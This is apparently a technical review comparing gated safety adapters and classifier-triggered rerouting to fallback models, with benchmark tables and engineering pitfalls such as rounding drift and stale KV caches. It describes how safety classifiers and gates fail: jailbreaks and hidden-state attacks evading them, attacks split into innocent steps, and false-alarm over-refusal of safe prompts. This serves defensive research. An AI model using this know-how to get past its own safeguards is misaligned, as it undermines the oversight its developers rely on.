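The table gives CLEAR's results as percentages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests, XSTest mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that resemble them, and GSM8K contains school math problems.

| Version | HarmBench attacks that succeed | Unsafe XSTest prompts refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused | GSM8K | MMLU |
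|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.25 | 88.50 | 2.80 | 75.06 | 66.76 |
| Full fine-tuning, always on | 2.00 | 94.00 | 10.80 | 66.34 | 63.86 |
| LoRA, always on | 0.00 | 82.50 | 6.40 | 66.72 | 64.18 |
| CLEAR, gated | 0.50 | 92.50 | 4.80 | 73.46 | 63.62 |

CLEAR cut attack success from 32.25% to 0.50%, but ordinary LoRA, which has no gate, cut it to zero. The gate did show a benefit in mathematics, where CLEAR scored 7.1 points above full fine-tuning and 6.7 above LoRA. On MMLU, which tests general knowledge, CLEAR scored the lowest of the four. A fully closed gate leaves the base model's output unchanged, so the 3.1-point drop on MMLU suggests that the gate was at least partly open on many ordinary exam questions.

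Even the gain in mathematics may not come from the gate alone. The researchers trained the always-on LoRA separately, and CLEAR's adapter differs from it in other ways, including a penalty on the size of its changes. *CLEAR* reports no run with its own adapter always fully on, which would have isolated the gate's effect.

The researchers tried several gates on Gemma 2, a smaller Google model, and the results give some indirect evidence that the quality of the gate matters. On GSM8K, the model scored 41.9% with a gate that used three layers and 34.4% with a similar gate that used one. The base model scored 46.5% and always-on LoRA scored 38.2%, so a poor gate can do worse than an always-on adapter.

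The results for four Qwen2.5 models are harder to interpret. Attack success fell to 2% or less on all of them, and performance on ordinary tasks barely changed, yet the average gate score was only 0.07 to 0.24 higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. That gap alone is compatible with two explanations. Both kinds of prompt may have received a similar amount of the adapter, in which case the results came mostly from the adapter rather than the gate, and the adapter happened to do little damage. Or all the scores may have been close to zero, with harmful prompts still receiving several times as much of the adapter as harmless ones.

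Yu and colleagues did run the missing kind of test. They removed MARI's gate, so that the adapters acted on every input:

| Model | TruthfulQA: base | TruthfulQA: always on | TruthfulQA: gated | MMLU: base | MMLU: always on | MMLU: gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 28.70 | 65.15 | 61.81 | 65.9 | 57.5 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 39.81 | 71.50 | 67.93 | 80.9 | 74.5 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 43.98 | 82.10 | 81.94 | 83.5 | 76.2 | 84.2 |

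In this system, the adapters produce the whole gain in truthfulness. The gate reduces that gain by 0.2 to 3.6 points but restores 7 to 9 points on MMLU, which returns each model to about its original score. With the gate but only one adapter, TruthfulQA scores were 16 to 26 points lower than with the full system, which has several.

But the gate may be repairing damage that only these adapters cause. Yu and colleagues also compared MARI with four other ways of editing hidden states, none of which used a gate. On the same models, all four stayed within half a point of the base model on MMLU. The best known, ReFT, raised Llama 3's TruthfulQA score to 50.58 with no loss on MMLU. The argument for the gate is therefore that it makes a stronger edit practical. An edit as mild as ReFT's would have gained little from a gate on these tests.

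MARI also improved safety much less than truthfulness. On 450 harmful requests, Llama 3's refusal rate rose from 85.1% to 86.6%, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's rose from 62.1% to 65.3%. The Qwen model refused slightly more without the gate, at 67.5%.

Krishna and colleagues also compared their larger adapter with and without its gate. They used StrongReject, a set of forbidden requests, to measure harmful compliance, and MT-Bench, where another language model grades the answers, to measure the quality of ordinary conversation. When the copied layers were always on, they cut the StrongReject score by 86% and kept 92% of the base model's MT-Bench score. With the gate, the same layers cut the StrongReject score by 83% and had no discernible effect on MT-Bench. The gate therefore reduced the safety gain by 3 points and recovered 8 points of conversation quality, a trade-off similar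 to MARI's.

The 93% cut that the small side network achieved with a gate calls for more caution, because the network achieved it only by writing the full answers to flagged requests, and it converses poorly on its own. StrongReject gives any unhelpful answer a low score, whether the model refused or wrote something useless. Useless answers may therefore account for part of the 93% cut, a problem that Krishna and colleagues mention for an earlier version of the network.

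If so, a false alarm also does more harm with this adapter, because a user with a harmless request gets a worse-written response. The MT-Bench results fit that explanation. Krishna and colleagues used the same detector design with both adapters, and the score fell 2% with the small network but did not fall measurably with the copied layers. But the difference is small enough that noise in the grading could also explain it.

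### Inputs unlike the training data

All three papers test their systems on some unfamiliar material, though none tests very widely. CLEAR was trained on WildJailbreak, so HarmBench and XSTest were both new to it. It blocked nearly all of HarmBench's requests, but on Gemma 2 it also refused 9.6% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which a gate is supposed to protect. The base model refused 4.8% of them, and always-on LoRA, which has no gate, refused 4.4%.

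The two tests can also give conflicting results on harmful prompts. When the researchers added CLEAR to a safety-trained descendant of Alpaca, an older open model, the share of HarmBench attacks that succeeded fell from 22.5% to 0.5%, but the same system refused only 46% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. Scoring may partly explain the difference. XSTest counts an answer as a refusal only if it opens with a standard phrase such as "I cannot", so a model that steers the conversation somewhere safe without using one appears to have complied. HarmBench's grader doesn't count vague or very short harmful answers as successful attacks.

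*CLEAR* also reports an attack that alters the hidden states directly instead of rewording the prompt. Over 100 harmful prompts, the attack succeeded against CLEAR 0%, 7.1% and 18.4% of the time at three depths in the model, compared with 54%, 48% and 31% against always-on LoRA. But CLEAR had an additional defence in this test, so the results are weak evidence of how well the gated adapter would work alone. This defence pulls suspicious hidden states back towards those of harmless prompts, more strongly when the gate's score is high. The researchers did not test conversations of several turns or large commercial models, and they warn that unfamiliar styles of jailbreak may get past the gate.

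MARI made its large gains on TruthfulQA on new questions similar to those used to train its adapters. Yu and colleagues had drawn 200 of the benchmark's 817 questions for training. GSM8K was the stricter test, because they had used no mathematics problems to set the gate's threshold. They kept the threshold fixed and varied only how much the gate was meant to block. Llama 3 lost 2.9 points on GSM8K when the gate was set to block half of the inputs that the edit would not help, 0.6 points at 70%, and nothing at 90%.

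This is encouraging for one unfamiliar subject, but Yu and colleagues do not claim that it extends to all others. Their two science tests are weaker evidence because they set the threshold partly using questions from the training set of one of them. They also give two different TruthfulQA scores for Llama 3 at the 90% setting, 64.81 in the GSM8K experiment and 61.81 in the main results. The adapters produce a large gain either way, but if the higher score is correct, the gate lowers truthfulness by 0.3 points rather than 3.3. Yu and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to fool the energy measure.

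Krishna and colleagues trained their detector on about 30,000 labelled prompts and their adapters on a separate collection of human preferences, so both StrongReject and MT-Bench were new to the system. But StrongReject consists of openly forbidden requests and MT-Bench of ordinary tasks, so neither tests disguised attacks or harmless questions that sound dangerous. The paper also gives no error rates for the detector as used in the gated system, so readers cannot check whether the copied layers lost 3 points of safety because the detector missed some requests.

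## How does rerouting work, and when is it preferred to an in-place change?

Rerouting can replace anything from a single matrix to the whole model. The more it replaces, the less the system can reuse of the work already done on the request.

### Replacing only the output layer

The last matrix in a language model, the output layer, turns the final hidden state into a score for every token the model could write next. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSwitch*, trained a second version of this matrix, which they call a refusal head. They had GPT-4o write refusals to harmful requests, each with an explanation, and trained the new matrix on those while leaving the rest of the model frozen. For each answer, the system chooses between the two matrices:

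next-token probabilities = softmax(R·h) if p > 0.5, and softmax(T·h) otherwise

Here h is the final hidden state, T is the original output layer, R is the refusal head, and p is the estimated probability that the model is about to give a harmful answer.

The detector computes p from two probes. One estimates how likely the request is to be harmful, and the other how likely the model is to comply with it:

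p = p(harmful request) × p(model complies)

If the two estimates are 0.9 and 0.3, p is 0.27 and the normal output layer stays in use, because the model will probably refuse without help. If they are 0.9 and 0.8, p is 0.72 and the refusal head takes over. The switch therefore depends on whether the model is about to write a harmful answer, whereas CAST checked only whether the request was harmful. Han and colleagues split the task between two probes after plotting the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. In the deeper layers, the boundary between harmful and harmless requests was almost perpendicular to the boundary between refusing and complying. The two probes together had an F1 score at least 4% higher than a single probe trained to predict harmful answers directly.

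The probes are small networks with fewer than a million parameters. The probe for harmful requests works best before the model starts writing. The probe for compliance improves once the answer has begun, so the system waits for three tokens before it decides. Waiting longer added little benefit.

The refusal head makes up about 6% of the model's parameters, which is large compared with a low-rank adapter. But using it adds almost no computation, because both paths are identical up to the output layer and the system can reuse all its earlier computation on the prompt.

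The table gives results for two of the four main models. SORRY-Bench and TrustLLM contain harmful requests, and their scores are the percentage of these requests that the model did not refuse. A higher XSTest score means the model refused fewer harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Alpaca-eval compares the model's answers to everyday requests with GPT-4's answers, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

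| Model and version | SORRY-Bench | TrustLLM | XSTest | Alpaca-eval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B), base | 58.11 | 19.19 | 73.50 | 32.58 | 68.10 |
| Llama 3.1, refusal head always on | 2.33 | 4.48 | 36.50 | 17.17 | 66.90 |
| Llama 3.1, SafeSwitch | 6.56 | 7.57 | 62.50 | 30.60 | 68.05 |
| Ministral (8B), base | 80.89 | 37.12 | 79.00 | 37.69 | 58.40 |
| Ministral, refusal head always on | 0.78 | 2.34 | 2.00 | 3.55 | 25.05 |
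| Ministral, SafeSwitch | 7.56 | 12.63 | 55.50 | 32.17 | 58.40 |

Ministral became nearly useless with the refusal head always on, and the gate recovered most of the loss. The remaining loss came largely from false alarms. Averaged over the four models, the detector wrongly flagged 9.7% of Alpaca-eval prompts, and the score fell by about 9% of its original value, roughly as expected if every false alarm turned a possible win into a losing refusal. On XSTest, the detector was wrong 21.4% of the time.

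The safety figures probably overstate the system's performance, because Han and colleagues trained the probes on SORRY-Bench and the refusal head on requests from both safety benchmarks. When they trained Llama's refusal head on TrustLLM alone, the model failed to refuse 29.56% of SORRY-Bench requests, up from 6.56% but still about half the base model's rate. On four other safety benchmarks, the rate fell from 4–13% for the base model to between 0% and about 4%, so the method does carry over to new requests, though the base model already refused most of these.

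### Falling back to a whole model

A second complete model can still try to help with a flagged request, whereas a refusal head can do little except refuse. In June 2026, Anthropic gave this as its reason for using rerouting in Claude Fable 5. When the safety classifiers flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered instead. Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions.

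*Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a two-stage design for Claude Opus 5, a probe followed by a second model. Cunningham and colleagues built the same design for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The checks cover everything the model reads. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists stored memory, web search results, files and material from connected services, in addition to the user's message. If someone asks Fable to summarise a folder and one of the files contains working attack code, the classifiers may flag the request even though the user typed nothing about hacking.

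Which model answers then depends on the subject of the flagged request. At launch, Opus 4.8 handled every category. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reported that Anthropic had divided the categories among models by the time it released Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* gives the corresponding rules for two other models.

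| Model asked for | Flagged cybersecurity request | Flagged biology request |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 answers | No fallback |

Anthropic matches each model's safeguards to its abilities. It considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at the long biology research projects that could lead to serious harm, so Opus 5 may answer biology questions that Fable 5 may not. In cybersecurity, Opus 5 has its own classifiers, which reroute flagged requests to Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 passed a hacking request to Opus 5, those classifiers could well flag it again.

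Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 block some flagged requests instead of rerouting them to a second model. They do this for attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, which a competitor could use to train its own model.

In Anthropic's apps, automatic switching is on by default. The user sees a notice that the model has changed and a label naming the model that wrote the answer. The conversation then stays on the fallback model unless the user switches back, in which case the classifiers may flag it again because it still contains the original request. If automatic switching is off, a flagged request pauses the conversation until the user edits the message or sends it to a less capable model.

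### Server-side and client-side fallback

Developers usually reach Anthropic's models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. There the default is reversed, and a flagged request gets a refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, explains that the refusal arrives as a successful response with the standard success code, 200. Monitoring software that counts only errors therefore won't record it. One field in the response gives "refusal" as the reason the model stopped, and another usually names a category such as "cyber" or "bio".

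With server-side fallback, Anthropic's servers make the second attempt. The developer adds a setting to the original request that either lets Anthropic choose the fallback model for each category or names up to three models to try in order. Anthropic restricts the choice, and for Fable 5.1 its *Fallback credit* lists only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as permitted models. If the classifiers flag the request, the server runs it on the fallback model and returns a single response, which names the model that answered and records every attempt.

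Only a classifier can trigger this fallback, so if the requested model is overloaded, the developer gets an ordinary error. If the fallback model is overloaded, the developer gets the refusal, so a service with too little spare capacity on the fallback model will refuse more requests at busy times.

In client-side fallback, the developer's own program retries a refused request. Anthropic supplies code that recognises a refusal and sends the same request to the next model on the developer's list, or developers can write the retry themselves. Each attempt takes a separate request, but client-side fallback works on any platform that offers the models, while Anthropic provides the server-side version on only a few.

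Both methods are meant to keep a conversation on the fallback model after a switch. The server stores the switch for about an hour and sends later requests straight to that model, which avoids an attempt that would probably fail again. Those later responses have no switch marker because no model declined during that turn. A developer who counts only the markers will therefore underestimate how often the fallback model answers, and can avoid this by checking the record of attempts instead.

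When several agents work on a job, only the agent that received the refusal moves to the fallback model (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). Different models may then write different parts of the result.

Most of the added cost comes from processing the conversation a second time. A service normally caches a model's processed version of a long conversation so that the model doesn't have to start again at each turn, but another model can't use that cache. Bricken and colleagues report that writing a cache costs 1.25 or 2 times the normal input price, depending on how long the cache lasts, and that reading one costs a tenth of the normal price. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, writing a new cache costs as much as at least 125,000 ordinary input tokens, while reading an existing one costs as much as 10,000. Anthropic usually gives a credit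 that removes the difference from the customer's bill. But the fallback model still has to process the whole conversation, and the user waits for both the declined attempt and the new one.

In June, Anthropic did not charge for the input of requests it blocked before any output. By September, it had begun charging for these requests when they were blocked in three categories: biology, AI development and the extraction of reasoning. It did this to discourage large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, and it chose these categories because it had measured few false alarms in them.

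### OpenAI's rerouting and what followed it

OpenAI used rerouting four months before Fable 5 appeared, when it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first launch it treated as High risk in cybersecurity. High means, roughly, that a model could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of serious vulnerabilities. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this but couldn't rule it out.

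Automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) notes that the purpose of a request is often unclear. Someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in a program may want to repair it or attack it.

The checks initially applied to whole accounts. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, affected users could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by joining Trusted Access, a programme in which individuals verify their identity. An account-level check responds to a pattern of activity, so it can catch someone who divides an attack into innocent-looking steps, but it can also send a harmless request to the weaker model because of what the user did earlier. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. The API's logs showed which model had answered, but at first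 only a test version of the command-line program displayed a notice of rerouting.

For GPT-5.6, by June 2026, OpenAI instead ran an additional safety check on flagged requests while the user waited. The user could also choose to retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model, and OpenAI promised that this control would not switch models silently. Account history still mattered, because after many risky-looking requests OpenAI could temporarily apply the additional checks to everything a user sent to the GPT-5.6 models Sol and Terra.

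OpenAI moved closer to an in-place change with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. *Safety overview* (2026) says OpenAI trained Astra so that its refusal boundary can be made stricter for users flagged as high risk. The same model answers these users, but it refuses a wider range of requests. The trigger for the stricter boundary could be a hidden instruction or a change to the model's hidden states, but OpenAI has not explained which mechanism it uses. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a 91.5% refusal rate for Astra in tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither announcement gives a separate result for the stricter boundary.

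OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, as it stood in November 2026, describes errors and temporary loss of access for API customers who send suspicious traffic to its specialist cybersecurity models, but no rerouting. OpenAI applies different safeguards in Codex, its programming product, so the API rules do not show whether Codex still reroutes any requests.

### The two designs compared

| | In-place change | Rerouting to another model |
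|---|---|---|
| What the two paths share | The original weights, and often the work already done on the prompt | The text of the conversation |
| Added cost and delay, beyond the detector | Little for a steering vector or side branch; a second run of the prompt in CLEAR | The declined attempt, and a second model's processing of the whole conversation |
| Predictability after the switch | Lower, because the effect varies with the input and the strength | Higher, because the fallback model behaves much as it does when users choose it directly |
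| Separate evaluation | Only in combination with the base model | Mostly possible, because the fallback model has its own test results |
| Visibility | The model's name stays the same, so the provider must announce the change | The model's name changes, but the provider must still report it |
| Loss on a mistaken switch | From almost nothing to a needless refusal | The difference in ability between the models, often for the rest of the conversation |

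SafeSwitch has features of both columns. Like an in-place change, it shares nearly everything with the base model, but testers can run its refusal head on every input and measure that path separately.

Whole-model fallback makes separate testing even easier. Anthropic tested Fable's classifiers on hacking tasks in a mode that blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and Fable made no progress. Because Opus 4.8 could not answer, the result reflected only what the classifiers let through. However, nobody tried to evade the classifiers in that test. A tester who leaves fallback on needs to know which model wrote each answer, or the score will mix the two. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute, records this automatically. Separate tests still miss some cases, such as when the fallback model has to continue a conversation that another model partly wrote.

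There is little direct evidence about which design works better. Han and colleagues compared SafeSwitch with Circuit Breaker, using the same training data for both. Circuit Breaker trains a model to change its own hidden states when it is about to produce something harmful. Llama failed to refuse 25% of SORRY-Bench requests with Circuit Breaker and 6.56% with SafeSwitch, while its Alpaca-eval scores were close, at 31.14 and 30.60 respectively. But Circuit Breaker has no separate detector, so SafeSwitch's advantage may come mostly from its probes rather than from replacing the output layer. A fair test would give both designs the same detector.

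Without such a test, the choice depends mainly on what the developer is worried about. Rerouting is better when the model's abilities are themselves the danger. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives to approved security organisations with some safeguards lifted. If Anthropic only steered Fable towards refusing, anyone who got around the steering could still use its hacking skills. If the request is rerouted to Opus 4.8, an attacker can get no more than Opus 4.8 can provide.

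A defender of in-place changes would answer that this protection depends on the detector, because an attacker whose trigger is missed reaches Fable in either design. Rerouting can also remove far more than the dangerous ability. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that Fable is not yet usable for professional biology research, because requests on subjects such as virology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. With a well-trained stricter boundary, like the one OpenAI describes for Astra, flagged users would still have the stronger model for every request it did not refuse.

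In-place changes are better than rerouting for correcting a particular fault in a model that otherwise suits the job. MARI raised Llama 3's truthfulness score and left its general knowledge intact, which a developer could not achieve by switching to a weaker model. An in-place change also works on a device with room for only one model, and it can be applied partially when the detector's confidence is low.

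One argument for rerouting is that adapters can have unpredictable effects. Hou and Wang's always-on adapter for news classification, for example, badly damaged a model's legal reasoning. If a gate mistakenly turned on such an adapter for a legal question, the user could get a much worse answer from a model with the same name, and the developer might never have tested for this. A developer who reroutes can at least look up how well the fallback model handles law.

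## What can go wrong at the moment of switching?

Even when the detector flags the right input, the switch can make the answer worse. Most of the faults below affect in-place changes, where the two paths share weights and stored computation, but switching mid-answer can also cause problems for rerouting.

### Weights that do not return to their old values

Merging adds an adapter's change to the weights, and subtracting the same change should restore them, but rounding can prevent this. Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant decimal digits. The gaps between the values it can hold widen as the numbers get larger. They are about 0.0000076 wide near 0.001 and eight times as wide near 0.01.

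Suppose a weight is 0.00099945 and an adapter changes it by 0.01000977. The computer can't store the exact sum, 0.01100922, so it stores the nearest available value, 0.01098633. Subtracting the change then leaves 0.00097656, which is 2.3% below the original weight. The rounding error was only 0.2% of the merged value, but it is a larger share of the original weight, which is about eleven times smaller. The relative error is therefore greatest for small weights with large changes.

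Repeating the switch with the same adapter does no further damage. Adding 0.01000977 to 0.00097656 gives exactly 0.01098633, so no rounding is needed. Under the standard rounding rule, repeated switching does no further damage to any weight, provided the program adds and subtracts exactly the same number each time.

Errors can build up when a server merges and subtracts different adapters in turn. If a second adapter changes the damaged weight by 0.01556396, merging and then subtracting it leaves the weight at 0.00103760, 3.8% above the original. Rounding goes up as well as down, so the errors partly cancel, but nothing restores the weight's original value. If a server switched among many adapters all day, its model could slowly drift from the one its developers had tested.

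The simplest fix is to keep a copy of the original weights and restore from it instead of subtracting. Every merge then starts from the original weights, so errors cannot accumulate. For a model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each, the copy takes 16 gigabytes. A side branch needs no copy because it doesn't change the weights.

Hugging Face's PEFT guide recommends the `merge_adapter` command for developers who may want to remove the adapter later, and describes `unmerge_adapter` as returning the base model. The merging instructions include no warning about rounding, but users have noticed its effect. In the forum thread *Model merging leads to different output*, someone merged a 32-bit adapter into a bfloat16 model and compared the outputs. About 10% of the final numbers were identical, the typical difference was 0.046 and the largest was 0.5. Someone replied that some loss of precision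 is "inevitable" and gets worse when the model stores its weights in fewer bits. In June 2024, another user reported on GitHub that PEFT gave different results with merged and unmerged weights. Both reports concern only merging, so they are not evidence of drift over repeated switches.

### One flagged request among 32

A merged adapter affects every request that shares the weights, including those that didn't trigger the switch. Suppose the detector correctly flags only one request in a batch of 32, and the program then merges an adapter. The other 31 users would also get answers from the altered model, even though the detector's log would record 32 correct decisions.

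A side branch prevents this by giving each request its own gate and, if necessary, its own adapter. The server can still calculate Wx for the whole batch in one large multiplication. But as *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) points out, the server cannot include different users' adapters in that multiplication. Running these small extra calculations one at a time would waste much of the hardware's capacity, so engineers have built special systems for them.

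*Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) describes how Punica, an early system, gathers the adapters that a batch needs and applies them together in a specialised GPU operation. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes another early system, which manages adapters and cached computation in a single pool of memory so that one machine can serve thousands of adapters. More recent work concentrates on where to keep the adapters. For example, Chameleon stores popular ones in idle GPU memory.

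Requests can slow each other down even when their calculations are kept separate. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports that adapters of different ranks interfere with each other when they share a server. Its system, LoRAServe, therefore places adapters on servers according to their rank and how often requests have used them. A flagged request that needs a large adapter could delay other requests on the same server, even though it cannot change their answers.

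*LoRA on the Go* (2025) picks adapters for each input, so, like a gated system, it must either merge the adapters or combine their outputs. It combines the outputs, because merging would require rebuilding the weights repeatedly, while combining only requires adjusting each adapter's scale.

Side branches must still be matched to the right requests. Hugging Face warns that when a developer assigns adapters request by request in PEFT, the list of adapter names must line up with the requests. If the list is off by one, the flagged request may run on the base model while a harmless request next to it gets the adapter.

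An adapter can also stay active after a switch and affect the next request. In the forum thread *Issue when trying to switch between different LoRa adapters*, the developer of an image-generation app reported that this sometimes happened. Someone replied that the library's command for removing a merged adapter may not undo the merge, and that an earlier version of the library had problems with using several adapters. Either could be the cause, whereas a small rounding error is unlikely to explain a whole adapter staying active.

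### Old keys and values under new weights

Even with the right adapter on the right request, the model may continue from computation it did before the switch. In each attention layer, the model turns every token into a key and a value. Later tokens use the keys to decide which earlier tokens are relevant, and they draw information from the corresponding values. For a token with hidden state x, the calculation is

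key = xWᴷ and value = xWⱽ

These numbers do not change as the model writes more text, so the server can store and reuse them. Engineers call this stored version of the conversation the KV cache.

Low-rank adapters commonly change the key and value weights, Wᴷ and Wⱽ. If the gate switches on after the model has processed the prompt, the stored keys and values come from the old weights, while those for new tokens come from the new weights. An adapter placed elsewhere can cause the same mismatch, because it changes the hidden states that later layers turn into keys and values. SafeSwitch avoids this by replacing only the output layer.

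The system can then recompute or mix. Recomputing means running the whole text through the model again with the adapter on, as CLEAR does in its second run of the prompt. This gives the same result as if the adapter had been on from the start. Mixing means keeping the old keys and values and applying the adapter only to new tokens. This takes almost no extra computation, but an ordinary adapter learned its task while altering every key and value, so its test scores are weak evidence of how well it works on a cache from the base model.

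Recomputing the cache takes much more work as conversations grow. *Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025) compares the work needed before the adapter can write its first token. With T cached tokens and n new ones, recomputing takes work that grows with (T + n)², while reusing the cache takes work that grows with T × n. For 10,000 cached tokens and 10 new ones, that is about 100 million units of work against 100,000. These figures leave out constant factors, so the actual reduction is much smaller than a thousandfold.

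A server can also accidentally reuse a cache computed with a different adapter. Many servers reuse cached computation between requests that begin with the same text, such as a long set of standing instructions. *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes how vLLM, a widely used open-source server, decides what it can reuse. vLLM divides the text into blocks and gives each block an identifier calculated from its tokens, everything before it, and extra details such as the adapter's ID. Requests with the same text but different adapters therefore get different identifiers and can't use each other's caches.

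This protection works only if the identifier reflects every change that affects the keys and values. If a program merged an adapter into the weights without clearing the cache or changing the ID, old blocks would still match. A gate with continuous strength creates a similar risk, because the same adapter produces different keys and values at strengths of 0.3 and 0.8 but keeps the same ID. vLLM lets developers add a value called a salt to a request, and only requests with the same salt share cached blocks. The feature exists for privacy, but a developer could use a different salt for each strength.

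A limited search found no public report of a server reusing one adapter's cache under another. This is weak evidence that the fault is rare, because a stale cache produces no error message, only a somewhat different answer. A related fault is documented in vLLM, where a change in the Python language made it easier to engineer two different texts with the same identifier. Such a collision would make the server use a cache computed from the wrong content. In February 2025, vLLM developer russellb (2025) proposed a fix in *Improve hash collision avoidance in prefix caching*, and vLLM has since adopted a stronger method of calculating identifiers by default.

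### How Activated LoRA reuses the base model's cache

Greenewald and colleagues, who work at IBM, designed an adapter for which mixing is the normal way to run. Activated LoRA leaves the weights unchanged for all tokens before a chosen point and applies the adapter only from that point on:

- before the switch: key = xWᴷ
- after the switch: key = x(Wᴷ + Δᴷ)

Here Δᴷ is the adapter's change to the key matrix. The values are computed the same way. Each token can draw only on tokens before it, so the keys and values from before the switch are identical to the base model's at every layer, and the adapter can use the existing cache unchanged.

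The adapter is also trained in this mixed form, whereas an ordinary LoRA that a developer turns on halfway is not. A short sequence of tokens, often three or four, marks where the adapter starts. A program usually adds this sequence, and in a gated system it could do so whenever the detector flags an input.

An ordinary adapter can change the prompt's keys and values to carry the information it needs, but Activated LoRA has to use the ones the base model stored. Greenewald and colleagues found that Activated LoRA sometimes needs a higher rank to compensate, though never above 32 in their experiments.

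In tests on seven models of up to 14 billion parameters, the base model wrote a 256-token answer, and an adapter then wrote a 16-token assessment of it. On prompts of 250 tokens, Activated LoRA completed the assessment roughly 2 to 7 times as fast as ordinary LoRA. On the longest prompts, it was more than 20 times as fast for most models, and up to 35 times.

In *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) then built a fuller version into vLLM and tested it on models of up to 123 billion parameters. With prompts of about 65,000 tokens, the adapter's step ran up to 58 times as fast and produced its first token over 100 times sooner. The benefit shrank when many long requests arrived together, because the server had to overwrite cached blocks before it could reuse them.

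These figures are for a short output after a very long prompt. An adapter that writes a full answer would probably gain less, since it would spend more of its time writing. But ordinary LoRA's recomputation can also delay other requests. When Li and colleagues sent the conversation back to the base model after the assessments, that request waited longer in the queue if the adapters were ordinary LoRA.

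The accuracy results are mixed. Greenewald and colleagues trained both kinds of adapter on seven tasks for each of four models. The median difference was zero, and the mean was 0.6 points in favour of ordinary LoRA, too small to distinguish from chance. Individual results varied widely, as the percentages for Llama 3.1 8B show:

| Task | Test examples | Ordinary LoRA | Activated LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
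| Classifying Bengali hate speech | 227 | 70.04 | 85.02 |
| Predicting effects in a process | 650 | 74.92 | 78.00 |
| Physics questions | 18 | 55.56 | 55.56 |
| Computer science questions | About 12 | 66.67 | 58.33 |
| Writing questions about social situations | 650 | 52.00 | 88.92 |
| Making small changes to Hindi sentences | 647 | 86.11 | 35.19 |
| Writing true-or-false questions | 189 | 98.95 | 92.11 |

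The two MMLU question sets are too small to support firm conclusions, but the Hindi task had 647 test examples and the score fell by 51 points. On a smaller Llama model it fell by 34 points, from 98.30% to 63.89%. Ordinary LoRA did almost as badly on the social questions, so unlucky training may explain some of the extreme results. Developers cannot conclude from an average change near zero that a particular adapter will keep its accuracy under the new design.

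The difference was smaller on jailbreak detection, a task closer to safety. Greenewald and colleagues trained both kinds of adapter for this task and tested them on unfamiliar data. Activated LoRA caught 86.3% of the jailbreaks with a false-positive rate of 1.3%, while ordinary LoRA caught 89.8% with a false-positive rate of 1.1%.

Switching back to the base model takes more work than switching the adapter on, because the base model can reuse its cache only up to the point where the adapter started and has to process everything the adapter wrote. Greenewald and colleagues consider this extra work minor because they expect adapters to write short outputs. It would matter more for an adapter that kept turning on and off during a long answer.

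### Switching in the middle of an answer

A detector that checks each token as the model writes may flag an answer that has already begun. If a refusal adapter switches on after the base model has written "Sure. The first step is to", the adapted model has to continue from the start of a helpful answer, which may be unlike anything in the adapter's training data. A fallback model has the same difficulty if it has to continue the partial answer.

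Han and colleagues' probe for compliance works because the hidden states contain information about whether the model is about to comply. The cached keys and values are computed from those hidden states, so a system that mixes caches may pass some of that information from the old path to the new one. Recomputing the cache removes the old internal state but leaves the promise in the text. Discarding the partial answer and starting again removes both, but it delays the response and, if the service displays text as the model writes it, makes the partial answer vanish in front of the user.

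The gate may also flicker. If the detector's score hovers near the threshold, small changes from token to token can switch the adapter on and off repeatedly. One remedy, also used in thermostats, is to set two thresholds. The score has to rise above the upper one to switch the adapter on and fall below the lower one to switch it off. Another remedy is a minimum dwell time, which makes the gate keep each new setting for a certain number of tokens.

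Here is how the three rules handle an invented run of scores:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| One threshold at 0.50 | Off | On | Off | On | Off | On | Off | Off |
| On above 0.50, off below 0.40 | Off | On | On | On | On | On | Off | Off |
| One threshold, dwell time of three tokens | Off | On | On | On | Off | Off | Off | Off |

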